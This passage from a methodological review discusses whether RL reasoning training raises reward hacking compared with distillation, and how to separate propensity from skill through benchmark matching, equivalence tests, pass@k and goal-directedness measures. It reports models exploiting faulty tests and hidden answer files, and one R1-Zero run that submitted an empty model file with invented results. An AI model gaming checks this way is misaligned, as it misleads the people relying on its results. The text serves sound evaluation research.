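In three of the study's four pairs, the model had no reasoning training before RL: DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, and Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B. The fourth pair came from OLMo 3, whose earlier version had already learned to imitate reasoning traces. The exploit rate rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% in relative terms.

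Within each pair, the later model was developed from the earlier one and both faced the same tasks, but they were not equally skilled. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the earlier models had more trouble making progress in complicated settings such as data entry, which sometimes made exploitation impossible. This affects their most striking figure, the average rise of 301% in the three coding settings, because data entry is one of them. If a model could reach the loophole in 20% of runs before RL and 80% after, its exploit rate would rise by 300% with no change in its propensity to exploit. A rise from 30% to 81% would account for the 170% increase in the most affected pair.

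The design better controls for differences in how much models need an exploit. No model can complete the task honestly in the sales, data-entry or programming settings, so a weaker model has no more need of an exploit than a stronger one. The programming settings still require some skill, because a run counts as an exploit only if the program passes every test, including the faulty one.

Opportunity is a much weaker explanation in the two multiple-choice settings, where the prompt points out the loophole. RL raised the average exploit rate in seven of the eight settings, so it must have raised it in at least one of these two. That increase is hard to attribute to RL models reaching more loopholes or needing them more. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tried to include exploits that take little skill, to allow comparisons between weak and strong models. The average rise of 43% outside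 coding is therefore better evidence of a change in propensity than the larger rise in coding.

Even there, the models before and after RL differ in how much they reason before acting. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of six leading models without changing their weights. For Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro, they raised the reasoning limit from 2,480 to 16,000 tokens. All six models exploited more at high effort than at low effort, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. Some of the increase after RL could therefore come from longer reasoning alone. But two Claude models exploited as much or more with reasoning turned off, so the relationship is not simple.

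The OLMo pair comes closest to a comparison of distillation with RL, because its earlier model had trained on text written by QwQ-32B and R1. It also shows the smallest rise, 32%, compared with at least 56% in the other pairs. One explanation is that imitation had already passed on much of the teachers' tendency to exploit. Another is that the earlier OLMo model was already fairly skilled, which left less room for an effect of opportunity. The pair can't show which explanation is right, partly because the later model also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers (direct preference optimization). The OLMo results also exclude data entry, since neither model had learned to use tools. And because the later model is the distilled model after more training, the comparison doesn't show what RL would have done without distillation.

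The study gives good reason to think that RL-based reasoning training raises exploitation beyond the tasks used in training, but it can't show how much of the rise is a change in propensity. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also couldn't determine whether the models were repeating exploits that RL had rewarded or had acquired a general style of reasoning that leads to exploits.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero

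Thaman measured a far larger gap in exploit rates, 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, and skill is less likely to explain it. Both models had the same tasks, tools and instructions, and they succeeded at similar rates, 77.8% for V3 and 81.2% for R1-Zero. The 95% confidence intervals for their exploit rates, 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero, do not overlap.

Differences in the need to exploit can't account for a 23-fold difference in exploit rates between models with such similar success rates. By the reported rates, R1-Zero failed slightly less often than V3, so it had slightly less need to exploit. However, Thaman scores correctness and exploitation separately, so a run that copies the right answer from a hidden file counts as a success. In the worst case, every one of R1-Zero's exploits produced a success that it could not have achieved without exploiting. Its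 success rate without exploits would then be about 67%, and its share of unsolved tasks would be less than one and a half times V3's.

Exploit rates also rose on harder versions of the tasks in all 13 models Thaman tested. These versions had more data, more decoys and tighter limits, but the same loopholes. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls, up from 12 on the standard tasks.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
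|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

How much a model needs an exploit clearly affects how often it uses one, even for models that never exploited the standard tasks, although the increases for the two Claude models are too small to be statistically reliable on their own. But even on much harder tasks, V3 used exploits less than a third as often as R1-Zero did on the standard ones.

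Opportunity is harder to rule out. If both models had the same propensity, R1-Zero would have to reach loopholes 23 times as often as V3. That seems unlikely for the simplest loopholes, which a model can find by listing the contents of a folder. Others take insight. In one run, R1-Zero read the script that would check its work and inferred that the script never loaded the machine-learning model it was supposed to have trained. It then submitted an empty model file with invented results. V3 may have noticed such loopholes less often, and the overall success rates don't measure this.

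The small samples are another reason for caution. Thaman tested each model on ten instances from each of four task families, plus 35 chains of linked tasks. Even if every instance contributed six scored steps, each family would have only 60 observations, and a single exploit would produce a rate of 1.7%. Adding all 35 chains to one family would still leave that rate above 1%. Yet the paper reports a rate between 0.4% and 0.8% for V3 in every family. Either the breakdown by family uses more runs than the paper describes or it contains an error. The overall gap probably doesn't depend on this, because the overall confidence intervals are far apart, but the claim that the gap appears in all four families deserves less weight.

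A more basic problem is that V3 and R1-Zero were trained differently after pretraining. DeepSeek used mainly supervised training to make V3 a usable assistant, whereas R1-Zero's rewards, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, depended only on correct answers and the required format. DeepSeek added training for helpfulness and harmlessness when it made R1. The gap could therefore mean that RL taught R1-Zero to exploit, or that supervised training taught V3 not to. R1, which had both kinds of training, exploited only 56% more than V3 in tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues. Those tests used different tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the smaller rise is consistent with the added training having restrained R1.

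Thaman calls the comparison observational for this reason, and cites other companies' models as support. GPT-4o had an exploit rate of 0.9%, while four of OpenAI's reasoning models ranged from 6.8% to 11.8%. Google's and Anthropic's models followed a similar pattern. Thaman does not claim that this rules out differences in capability or training data. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of evaluation failures, describes the DeepSeek result as suggestive evidence from one model family, which seems about right. The result is strong evidence that two ways of training the same base can produce very different exploit rates at similar levels of success, but weaker evidence that RL is the reason. It also doesn't test distillation from a reasoning model.

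### Correlating behaviour with capability

With more models, researchers can test directly whether a behavioural score follows skill. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed a general version of this test for safety benchmarks. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and arranged them in a matrix B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. After putting the columns on a common scale, they found the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. This is the first principal component, PC₁, and it gives each model i a single capability score:

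$$\text{Capability}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

The score captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 100% means the two orders are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

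TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, had a correlation of 81.2% with capability. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so TruthfulQA followed capability at least as closely as an ordinary capability test. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated highly with capability.

By contrast, two measures of propensity correlated negatively with capability. The correlation was −66.8% for a test of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer, and −49.9% for MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that records harmful and power-seeking choices. Higher scores meant safer behaviour, so the more capable models tended to behave worse. Ren and colleagues worry mainly about positive correlations, which let developers present a gain in capability as a gain in safety, but negative correlations are just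 as much of a problem when comparing training methods.

The same test gives an unstable result for exploit rates. Across the 13 models in Thaman's study, the rank correlation between task success and exploit rate is +0.06, which suggests no relationship. It rises to +0.59 without Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had high success rates and no exploits. Among the 12 models that Roth and colleagues ranked, the correlation between the cheating rate and the rate of winning without cheating is about +0.22.

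*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that small groups of models can be misleading. It compares models' scores for recognising unsafe behaviour with their scores for refusing to carry out harmful tasks. Across seven models the correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off, but across 18 models it was +0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The four pairs that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested contain only eight models.

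The choice of score also matters. On a benchmark that asks models to label recorded behaviour as safe or unsafe, Wang and colleagues found that MMLU scores had a correlation of +0.71 with accuracy averaged over the two labels, but only +0.16 with the share of safe records that a model labelled correctly.

A correlation near zero doesn't show that skill is irrelevant either. If stronger models find more loopholes but can solve more tasks without them, the two effects can cancel out, as in the arithmetic example where both models exploit 12% of tasks. A high correlation is also ambiguous, because the reasoning models in Thaman's study tend to be both more successful and more heavily trained with RL, and either factor could explain why they exploit more.

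Researchers can try to remove the influence of capability statistically. Wang and colleagues ranked the models on each measure, subtracted the part of each ranking that capability predicted, and correlated what remained. Refusal to carry out harmful tasks still correlated at +0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), so the adjustment doesn't erase every relationship. But it covered only the knowledge and reasoning that MMLU and GPQA measure, and left out tool use and planning, which are probably more important for finding a loophole in an agentic task.

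Adjusting for capability can also go too far, because some of the correlation may be real. Ren and colleagues accept that a safety benchmark can measure a genuine property and still follow capability closely, if more capable models have more of that property. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, give an example in which safety instead gets worse with capability. GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can help to design a weapon and GPT-2 can't. The added danger is real even though it comes entirely from capability.

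Agency is probably connected to skill in a similar way. A model that tries another approach after a failed step will solve more problems, and trying again is also part of being agentic. If RL improves a model's scores by making it more persistent, adjusting for skill will remove some of the effect researchers are looking for. For example, R1-Zero's habit of stopping to rework a solution probably contributed to both its accuracy in mathematics and its persistence. Comparing it with an equally accurate model would remove the part of its persistence that leads to correct answers.

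## Matching the models on benchmark accuracy

The simplest way to control for skill is to compare agency only between models that are equally accurate on a capability benchmark. Medical researchers use a similar method when they can't assign treatments at random. They pair each treated patient with an untreated patient who has a similar score summarizing their relevant characteristics. *Optimal caliper widths for propensity-score matching* describes the common practice of accepting a pair only if the two scores differ by no more than a set amount, called the caliper.

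### Forming the pairs

The researcher first chooses the benchmarks, the largest acceptable difference in score (the margin) and the rule for forming pairs. Two finished models will rarely match by chance, so the researcher then scores many checkpoints from each arm, all trained from the same base model. The researcher pairs checkpoints from opposite arms whose scores differ by no more than the margin, and runs the agency tests only on these pairs.

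The order matters because a margin usually leaves some choice. Suppose an RL checkpoint scores 60%, two distilled checkpoints score 58% and 62%, and the margin is 3 points. Either distilled checkpoint is an acceptable match, so a researcher who already knew that one had an exploit rate of 6% and the other 12% could pick whichever gave the more interesting result. Maruo, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Instability of estimation results based on caliper matching with propensity scores*, warn of the same problem in medicine, where forming pairs in random order lets analysts cherry-pick. A fixed rule, such as taking the closest pair first and using each checkpoint only once, removes the choice.

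There is no standard margin for treating two models as matched on accuracy. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 percentage points because the differences of interest were 30 to 48 points, so anything under 5 was negligible. The same reasoning works for agency. If the exploit rate changes by about half a point for every point of accuracy, a 4-point mismatch in accuracy could produce a 2-point gap in exploit rates. That would matter little compared with the 13-point gap Thaman measured between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, but it would explain most of a 3-point gap.

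### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

A significance test can miss a real difference between two models if the benchmark has too few questions. The common shortcut of treating two scores as equal unless they differ significantly therefore makes it easier to find a match on a smaller benchmark. On a 30-question benchmark, one model could get 12 right and another 18, and a standard test that treats the two scores as independent would not find the difference significant at the 5% level.

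Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains a method that puts the burden of proof the other way round. The researcher provisionally assumes that the true difference is at least as large as the margin, and calls the models equivalent only if the data rule this out in both directions. With an observed difference d, a standard error SE and a margin m, both of these conditions must hold:

$$\frac{d+m}{SE} \geq 1.645 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{d-m}{SE} \leq -1.645$$

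This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between −m and +m.

Suppose two models answer the same 500 questions, the first gets 300 right (60%) and the second 310 (62%), and the margin is 5 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formulas for the standard error. Each score on its own has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 points. If the models had answered different questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.1 points. Because they answered the same ones, the researcher can compare them question by question, which is more precise. Say that only the second model solved 65 of the questions and only the first solved 55, so that they disagreed on 120, or 24%. The standard error of the difference is then

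$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.24 - 0.02^2}{500}} \approx 0.022$$

or 2.2 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that this is typical: the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of a single score.

The 2-point difference is less than one standard error, so it is far from significant. The models also fail the equivalence test, because the 90% interval runs from −1.6 to 5.6 points and so extends past the 5-point margin. The data therefore don't establish either that the models differ or that they are within 5 points of each other. With 750 questions and the same percentages, the interval would end at 4.9 points and the pair would pass.

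Scores can also differ detectably and still count as equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026) tested whether models did equally well on puzzles in English and Korean, using a margin of 10 points. Four models showed a statistically detectable difference between the languages, but none of the differences was larger than 4.8 points, so all four models still counted as equivalent.

A researcher who doesn't want to defend a particular margin can report the smallest one the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. In the example above, that margin is 2 + 1.645 × 2.2, or about 5.6 points, and readers can decide whether that is close enough.

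Small margins require large tests. The number of questions needed for an 80% chance of passing, if the two models really are equal, is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \, p_d}{m^2}$$

where p_d is the share of questions on which exactly one model is right. If that share is 24%, a margin of 5 points takes about 820 questions, 3 points about 2,300 and 2 points about 5,100. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives tables of such numbers for models compressed to save memory. The formula behind those tables gives only about a 60% chance of passing, not the stated 80%, so the true requirements are about 40% higher.

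Singh also shows that two models can have the same accuracy but get different questions right. Of 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, 145 had exactly equal accuracy, and this happened in 128 of them.

### One attempt or many

Two models with the same single-attempt accuracy can differ greatly in how many problems they solve when given more attempts. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with 256 attempts per problem, the first model still solves only half of the problems while the second solves practically all of them.

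Distillation and RL may well produce a difference of this kind. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* tested RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models beat their base models, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and math problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The researchers also followed one RL run on the 7-billion-parameter model and tested the model on competition problems outside its training data.

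| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success at large k. The researchers read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that the base model had solved, and 24 of the 25 problems had at least one solution with valid reasoning. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. An RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

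In the same study, the distilled model stayed ahead of its base model at every value of k. A distilled checkpoint and an RL checkpoint that tie at k = 1 could therefore be far apart at k = 256, with the distilled one ahead. The study doesn't show this directly, because its distilled and RL-trained models were not tied at k = 1. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports pass@1 scores on AIME 2024 of 52.3% for the same distilled model and 28.0% for the same RL-trained model.

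A single RL run provides a cleaner example. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems for 20 epochs. Between epochs 5 and 20, its average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. A researcher matching on pass@1 would treat these two checkpoints as equally skilled.

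Chen and colleagues nevertheless dispute the conclusion that RL adds nothing new. They found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times in a row became solvable early in RL, although the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. They attribute this to training on problems the model can already solve some of the time. The model made eight attempts at each problem during training. If one succeeds, the chance of success per attempt is probably around 1/8, which would make the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) 1 − (7/8)^256, or almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it does make the model's answers less varied. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They used a single training set and models of about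 7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

Other studies disagree about whether RL expands the range of problems a model can solve. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) trained a vision-language model to solve mazes. The base model never solved a maze with two turns in 512 attempts, whereas the RL-trained version succeeded about 10% of the time. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that early RL may narrow what a model can solve and that prolonged RL can widen it. But *The Invisible Leash* (2025) found narrowing even after unusually long RL. On one counting puzzle, such a model solved 28% of questions in one attempt, compared with 4% for its base model. With 1,024 attempts, the base model solved 40% and the RL-trained model 30%.

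Hochlehnert and colleagues saw no consistent loss at up to ten attempts, though that is too few to test a claim about hundreds of attempts. In their results, DeepScaleR, which was trained with RL, beat its starting model on AIME 2024 by 9.0 points at one attempt but by only 0.2 at ten. The lead of s1.1, a distilled model, over its own starting model grew from 5.7 points to 13.5. The two models also differ in size and starting point, so this only hints at an effect of training method.

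Researchers dispute whether RL can teach a model to solve new problems, but matching does not require settling this. It only matters that equal pass@1 scores can hide a difference at larger k, which the results from Chen and colleagues show as clearly as the work they criticise. This difference matters for agency because a model with more varied attempts gains more from trying again after a failure, and probably has a better chance of finding an unusual loophole. A researcher should therefore report both pass@1 and pass@k, with k set to roughly the number of attempts the agency test allows. If no pair of models matches on both, the researcher should choose which metric to match on based on the design of the agency test, not the results.

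### Noisy scores and misleading matches

Many reasoning benchmarks are too small to support a close match. The mathematics competitions AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 have 30 and 40 problems, so one more correct answer raises a score by 3.3 or 2.5 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and found that scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, also changed scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed them by up to 8.

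The software that marks the answers can matter even more. Singh changed only the rule for extracting final answers from a model's existing output, and the model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. A rule that suits one model's writing style better than the other's could create a false match or hide a real one.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging over at least ten runs for small benchmarks. This reduces the noise from sampling different answers to a question, which Wang distinguishes from the noise due to the particular questions in the test. The sampling noise was typically more than twice as large on MATH-500, so averaging is well worth doing. But it cannot show how the models would have done on a different set of questions.

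Noise makes a match less precise and, if the two arms have different average scores, also biases it in a predictable direction. Suppose the true scores of the RL checkpoints average 50% and those of the distilled checkpoints average 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 points in each arm. Suppose too that measurement adds random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, which is typical of a single run on AIME. The researcher pairs one checkpoint from each arm, both with a measured score of 55%.

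The RL checkpoint has scored unusually well for its arm, and on average part of that is luck. The distilled checkpoint has scored unusually badly, and part of that is bad luck. On a second test, each would tend to move back towards its own arm's average, which statisticians call regression to the mean. If the scores and errors follow normal distributions, the expected true score is

$$E[\text{true} \mid \text{measured}] = \mu + r\,(\text{measured} - \mu), \qquad r = \frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{error}}^2}$$

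where μ is the arm's average and r is the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects real differences. Here r is 0.5, so the expected true scores are 52.5% for the RL checkpoint and 57.5% for the distilled one. The pair looks perfectly matched, but the distilled model is really 5 points better. Any effect of those 5 points on the exploit rate would look like an effect of the training method.

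More precise measurement reduces the hidden gap. If all the error came from sampling answers, averaging ten runs would raise r to 0.91 and shrink the gap to about 0.9 points. Health researchers face the same problem when they match groups on earlier outcomes. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* notes that such matching reduces bias in some settings and creates it in others.

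Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the pairs on one set of questions and confirming them on a different set. Luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so the second gives a fair estimate of the remaining gap, and the equivalence test should use those scores. Researchers should drop pairs that fail or report them as unmatched. Trying new pairs on the second set until one passes would select on luck again.

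### Equal scores from unequal amounts of reasoning

One model may write far more text than another to reach the same score. Hu and colleagues recorded the average response length of their distilled model and several RL-trained models from the same 32-billion-parameter base. The table shows results for two of the RL-trained models on MATH-500 and the much harder HMMT, a high-school mathematics tournament.

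| Model | MATH-500 | Tokens per response | HMMT 2025 | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 93.8% | 4,239 | 34.6% | 16,609 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (RL) | 90.7% | 4,230 | 20.9% | 10,940 |
| SimpleRL (RL) | 89.2% | 662 | 5.4% | 1,190 |

If models within 5 points of each other count as matched, the distilled model and SimpleRL would match on MATH-500, although the distilled model wrote more than six times as much. On HMMT, they are 29 points apart. An easy benchmark hides such differences because every model scores near the top, so a matching test should be hard enough to leave room for improvement.

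Giving both models the same token limit doesn't solve the problem, because SimpleRL would leave most of a 32,768-token limit unused. Published scores are also often measured under different limits. Hochlehnert and colleagues allowed most models 32,768 tokens but gave models built on Qwen2.5-Math only 4,096, and found that a tight limit can lower accuracy considerably.

If the agency test has a lower token limit than the benchmark, a model that depends on long reasoning will be less capable during the agency test than its benchmark score indicates. Reasoning-effort tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning may also raise the exploit rate directly. So the researcher should measure accuracy under the agency test's token limit, report how many tokens each model uses, and say whether the models still match when given similar token budgets.

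Cutting responses off at equal lengths may suppress the persistence under study, because a model that has learned to check its work and start again will write more. It therefore makes sense to report one comparison at each model's natural length and another at a fixed length limit.

### Equal in mathematics, unequal elsewhere

Two models with similar accuracy on one benchmark can differ on another, even within mathematics. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested many 7-billion-parameter models under the same conditions. Two of these models, Open Reasoner Zero (trained by RL) and s1.1 (distilled from R1), come close to being a matched pair.

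| Benchmark | Open Reasoner Zero (RL) | s1.1 (distilled) |
|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 19.7% | 19.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 15.7% | 21.0% |
| MATH-500 | 83.9% | 80.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 47.6% | 48.2% |
| Minerva | 31.6% | 37.5% |

The two models tie on AMC 2023 and are almost level on AIME 2024, but s1.1 leads by more than 5 points on AIME 2025 and Minerva, and Open Reasoner Zero leads by 3 points on MATH-500. A researcher who chose the benchmark after seeing these scores could present the models as equal or either one as better. Even a perfect match in accuracy would not isolate the effect of RL, because Open Reasoner Zero began from the Qwen2.5 base model and s1.1 from an instruction-tuned version.

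The change between the two AIME tests may not be due to chance. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the scores of RL-trained models tended to drop more from the 2024 test to the 2025 one, which they interpret as overfitting to familiar benchmarks. If one arm has trained on problems similar to the test, its score overstates its skill, and matching on that score will pair it with a stronger model. Matching on recent questions that neither arm could have seen is safer.

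Two models with similar accuracy on one benchmark can also differ widely on another because of the answer format. DAPO-32B tends to give integer answers. In tests by Hu and colleagues, it scored 32.9% on AIME 2025, where every answer is an integer, and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B scored 33.3%. On MATH-500, DAPO-32B scored more than 20 points lower than Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B.

Agentic tasks differ from mathematics by much more than this, because they require skills that competition problems never test, such as searching files, calling tools and keeping track of earlier results. The OLMo models, for instance, had not learned to use tools at all. One method's advantage also may not carry over from task to task. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) trained models to answer questions about cause and effect. On questions about correlations and interventions, RL generalised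 better than supervised training in models with at least 7 billion parameters, but it generalised worse on questions about what would have happened otherwise. In 3-billion-parameter models, supervised training generalised better on all three types of question. A pair matched on one type of question could easily be unequal on another, so the benchmarks should cover the skills that the agency test requires and include agentic tasks.

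### What a defensible match would include

A defensible match would start with two arms trained from the same base model. Before the agency tests, the researcher would write and date a plan that fixes the benchmarks, margin, pairing rule, number of attempts and token limit. With a margin of 3 points, confirming the pairs would take roughly 2,300 questions, in addition to a separate set for choosing them. All the AIME papers together contain far fewer questions, so the researcher would have to combine several larger benchmarks and check that the models match both overall and on each kind of skill. The researcher would publish the remaining difference for every pair, with its 90% interval, at one attempt and at many, along with the average number of tokens.

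The plan should also include a comparison in which the true difference is known to be zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which measures changes in how models tend to behave, compares two samples from the same model to see how large a difference noise alone produces. A researcher comparing distillation with RL could do the same with two sets of runs from one checkpoint. If the gap in exploit rates between the matched models is no larger than the gap between those two sets, it is not evidence that the training method made a difference.

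## Matching on task success, and on separately measured sub-skills

Mathematics scores may not capture the skills an agent needs, so researchers can match models on agentic tasks instead. For example, if the agency test consists of office tasks with loopholes, they can pair distilled and RL checkpoints that complete the same share of such tasks. The match then takes tool use and planning into account, because both contribute to success.

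Separate tests of those skills are a weaker basis for matching, because models often fail to combine skills they have. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, reports that accuracy on single tool calls does not predict success on tasks with several dependent calls. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the problem with two-step questions. In one, the model is given a tiled kitchen and a carpeted bedroom and has to work out how many square meters to mop. It must recognize that carpets aren't mopped, then multiply two numbers. On average, 16 representative models got both steps right separately on 80% of questions but answered only 51% of the combined questions correctly.

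Two models can therefore have similar sub-skill scores but perform differently on the full task. Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.3 70B got both steps right separately on 88.9% and 90.0% of questions, respectively, but scored 60.6% and 73.3% on the combined questions. Matching on full-task success would not have paired these two models.

### When persistence is part of success

The main objection to matching models on task success is that persistence itself raises success, so among models that succeed equally often, the more persistent ones tend to be less skilled.

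Suppose one model makes one attempt at each task and another makes up to three, and both complete 60% of tasks. If attempts are independent, the first model succeeds on 60% of its attempts and the second on only about 26%, because 1 − 0.74³ is roughly 0.6. The models match on task success, but the first is more than twice as likely to succeed on any single attempt. If the second model also exploits more loopholes, the cause could be its training, or it could be that the model is less often able to solve a task without them.

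Matching on task success can also remove the effect that the researcher wants to measure. Suppose distillation and RL both produce models that succeed on 40% of attempts, but RL also teaches its model to try three times. The RL model then completes 78% of tasks and the distilled model 40%, so they don't qualify as a pair. An RL checkpoint with the same skill per attempt matches the distilled model's success rate only if it still stops after one attempt, so the matched pair shows no difference in persistence. Statisticians call this over-adjustment, because the researcher has held constant something that the training changed.

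Matching on task success is still useful in practice. A company choosing between two agents that complete the same share of its tasks may want to know which one exploits more loopholes, whatever the reason. But a researcher who wants to find out whether RL makes a model more persistent needs a measure of skill that persistence affects as little as possible.

### Comparing a model with its own skill

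Everitt and colleagues developed the most complete answer to this problem in April 2025. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". To measure it, they compare what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by using its skills fully:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{achieved}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{attainable}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

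Each R is an average return, or score on a task, such as the height of a tower. R_achieved is the model's actual return, and R_random is the return from choosing at random. R_attainable is the return the model would get if it performed each part of the task as well as it does when given that part alone. A GD of 1 means the model used all its relevant skill, 0 means it did no better than chance, and a negative value means it did worse than chance. A value clearly above 1 suggests that the researcher has underestimated the model's skill.

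In the following example, two models achieve the same return but differ in skill.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved return | 15 | 15 |
| Random return | 12 | 12 |
| Attainable return | 18 | 15 |
| GD | 3/6 = 0.5 | 3/3 = 1.0 |

A researcher matching on success would treat these models as equals. The ratio shows that model A used only half of its advantage over random play, while model B used all of its advantage. A model can also have a GD of 1 and still perform badly if it has little skill but uses all of it.

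To compare distillation with RL, a researcher would calculate GD for checkpoints from both arms. The checkpoints would not need equal success rates, because the formula already allows for differences in skill. Choosing checkpoints with similar attainable returns would still be sensible. Otherwise the researcher would be assuming that failing to use half of a large skill shows the same lack of goal-directedness as failing to use half of a small one.

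### The block-stacking tasks

Everitt and colleagues tested the idea in a text-based world containing three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A tool measures a block's height with a random error whose standard deviation is 10% of the height. For a 9 cm block, the typical error is about 0.9 cm for one reading and 0.45 cm for the average of four. The researchers tell the model that the readings are noisy and that it can take as many as it likes.

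The simplest task is to build the tallest tower from two blocks. To find the attainable return, Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that estimates heights with those errors but makes no other mistakes. Suppose the blocks are 9.0, 8.6 and 8.2 cm tall, and the simulation draws errors of −0.6, 0 and +0.4 cm. The estimates are 8.4, 8.6 and 8.6 cm, so the agent stacks the second and third blocks. Its tower is 16.8 cm tall, while the best possible one is 17.6 cm. The attainable return is the average over 10,000 such simulations, and the random return comes from stacking two blocks chosen at random.

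Three other tasks combine more skills.

| Task | What the model has to do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as tall as possible | Listing arrangements, calculating their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Choose and build two such towers despite disruptions | The same three, plus building a given arrangement |
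| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | All five |

The disruptions test whether a model keeps working toward its goal. Each action has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each update from the environment has a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. For these tasks, the simulation links the skills in sequence. In the cognitive effort task, for example, it draws the number of arrangements the model could produce, generates that many at random, adds an error to each calculated height and picks the arrangement that appears best. It then adds a selection error of the size the model made when tested on selection alone.

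Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on every task and subtask for each number of blocks. Most did not use their full skill. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall on the information gathering and combined tasks was small enough that it could be noise.

The shortfall often came from taking too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when building a tower than when only estimating a height. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, and one reading was 11.32 cm, taller than any block could be. The model wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it didn't, and it built towers that were not the best available.

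GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o resembled model A in the example. They were almost perfect at building a given arrangement when that was their only task, but they did no better than the other models on the plan-and-execute task, so their GD was lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash also made mistakes on the plan-and-execute task, but their GD was very high because they built about as well in that task as in the separate building test.

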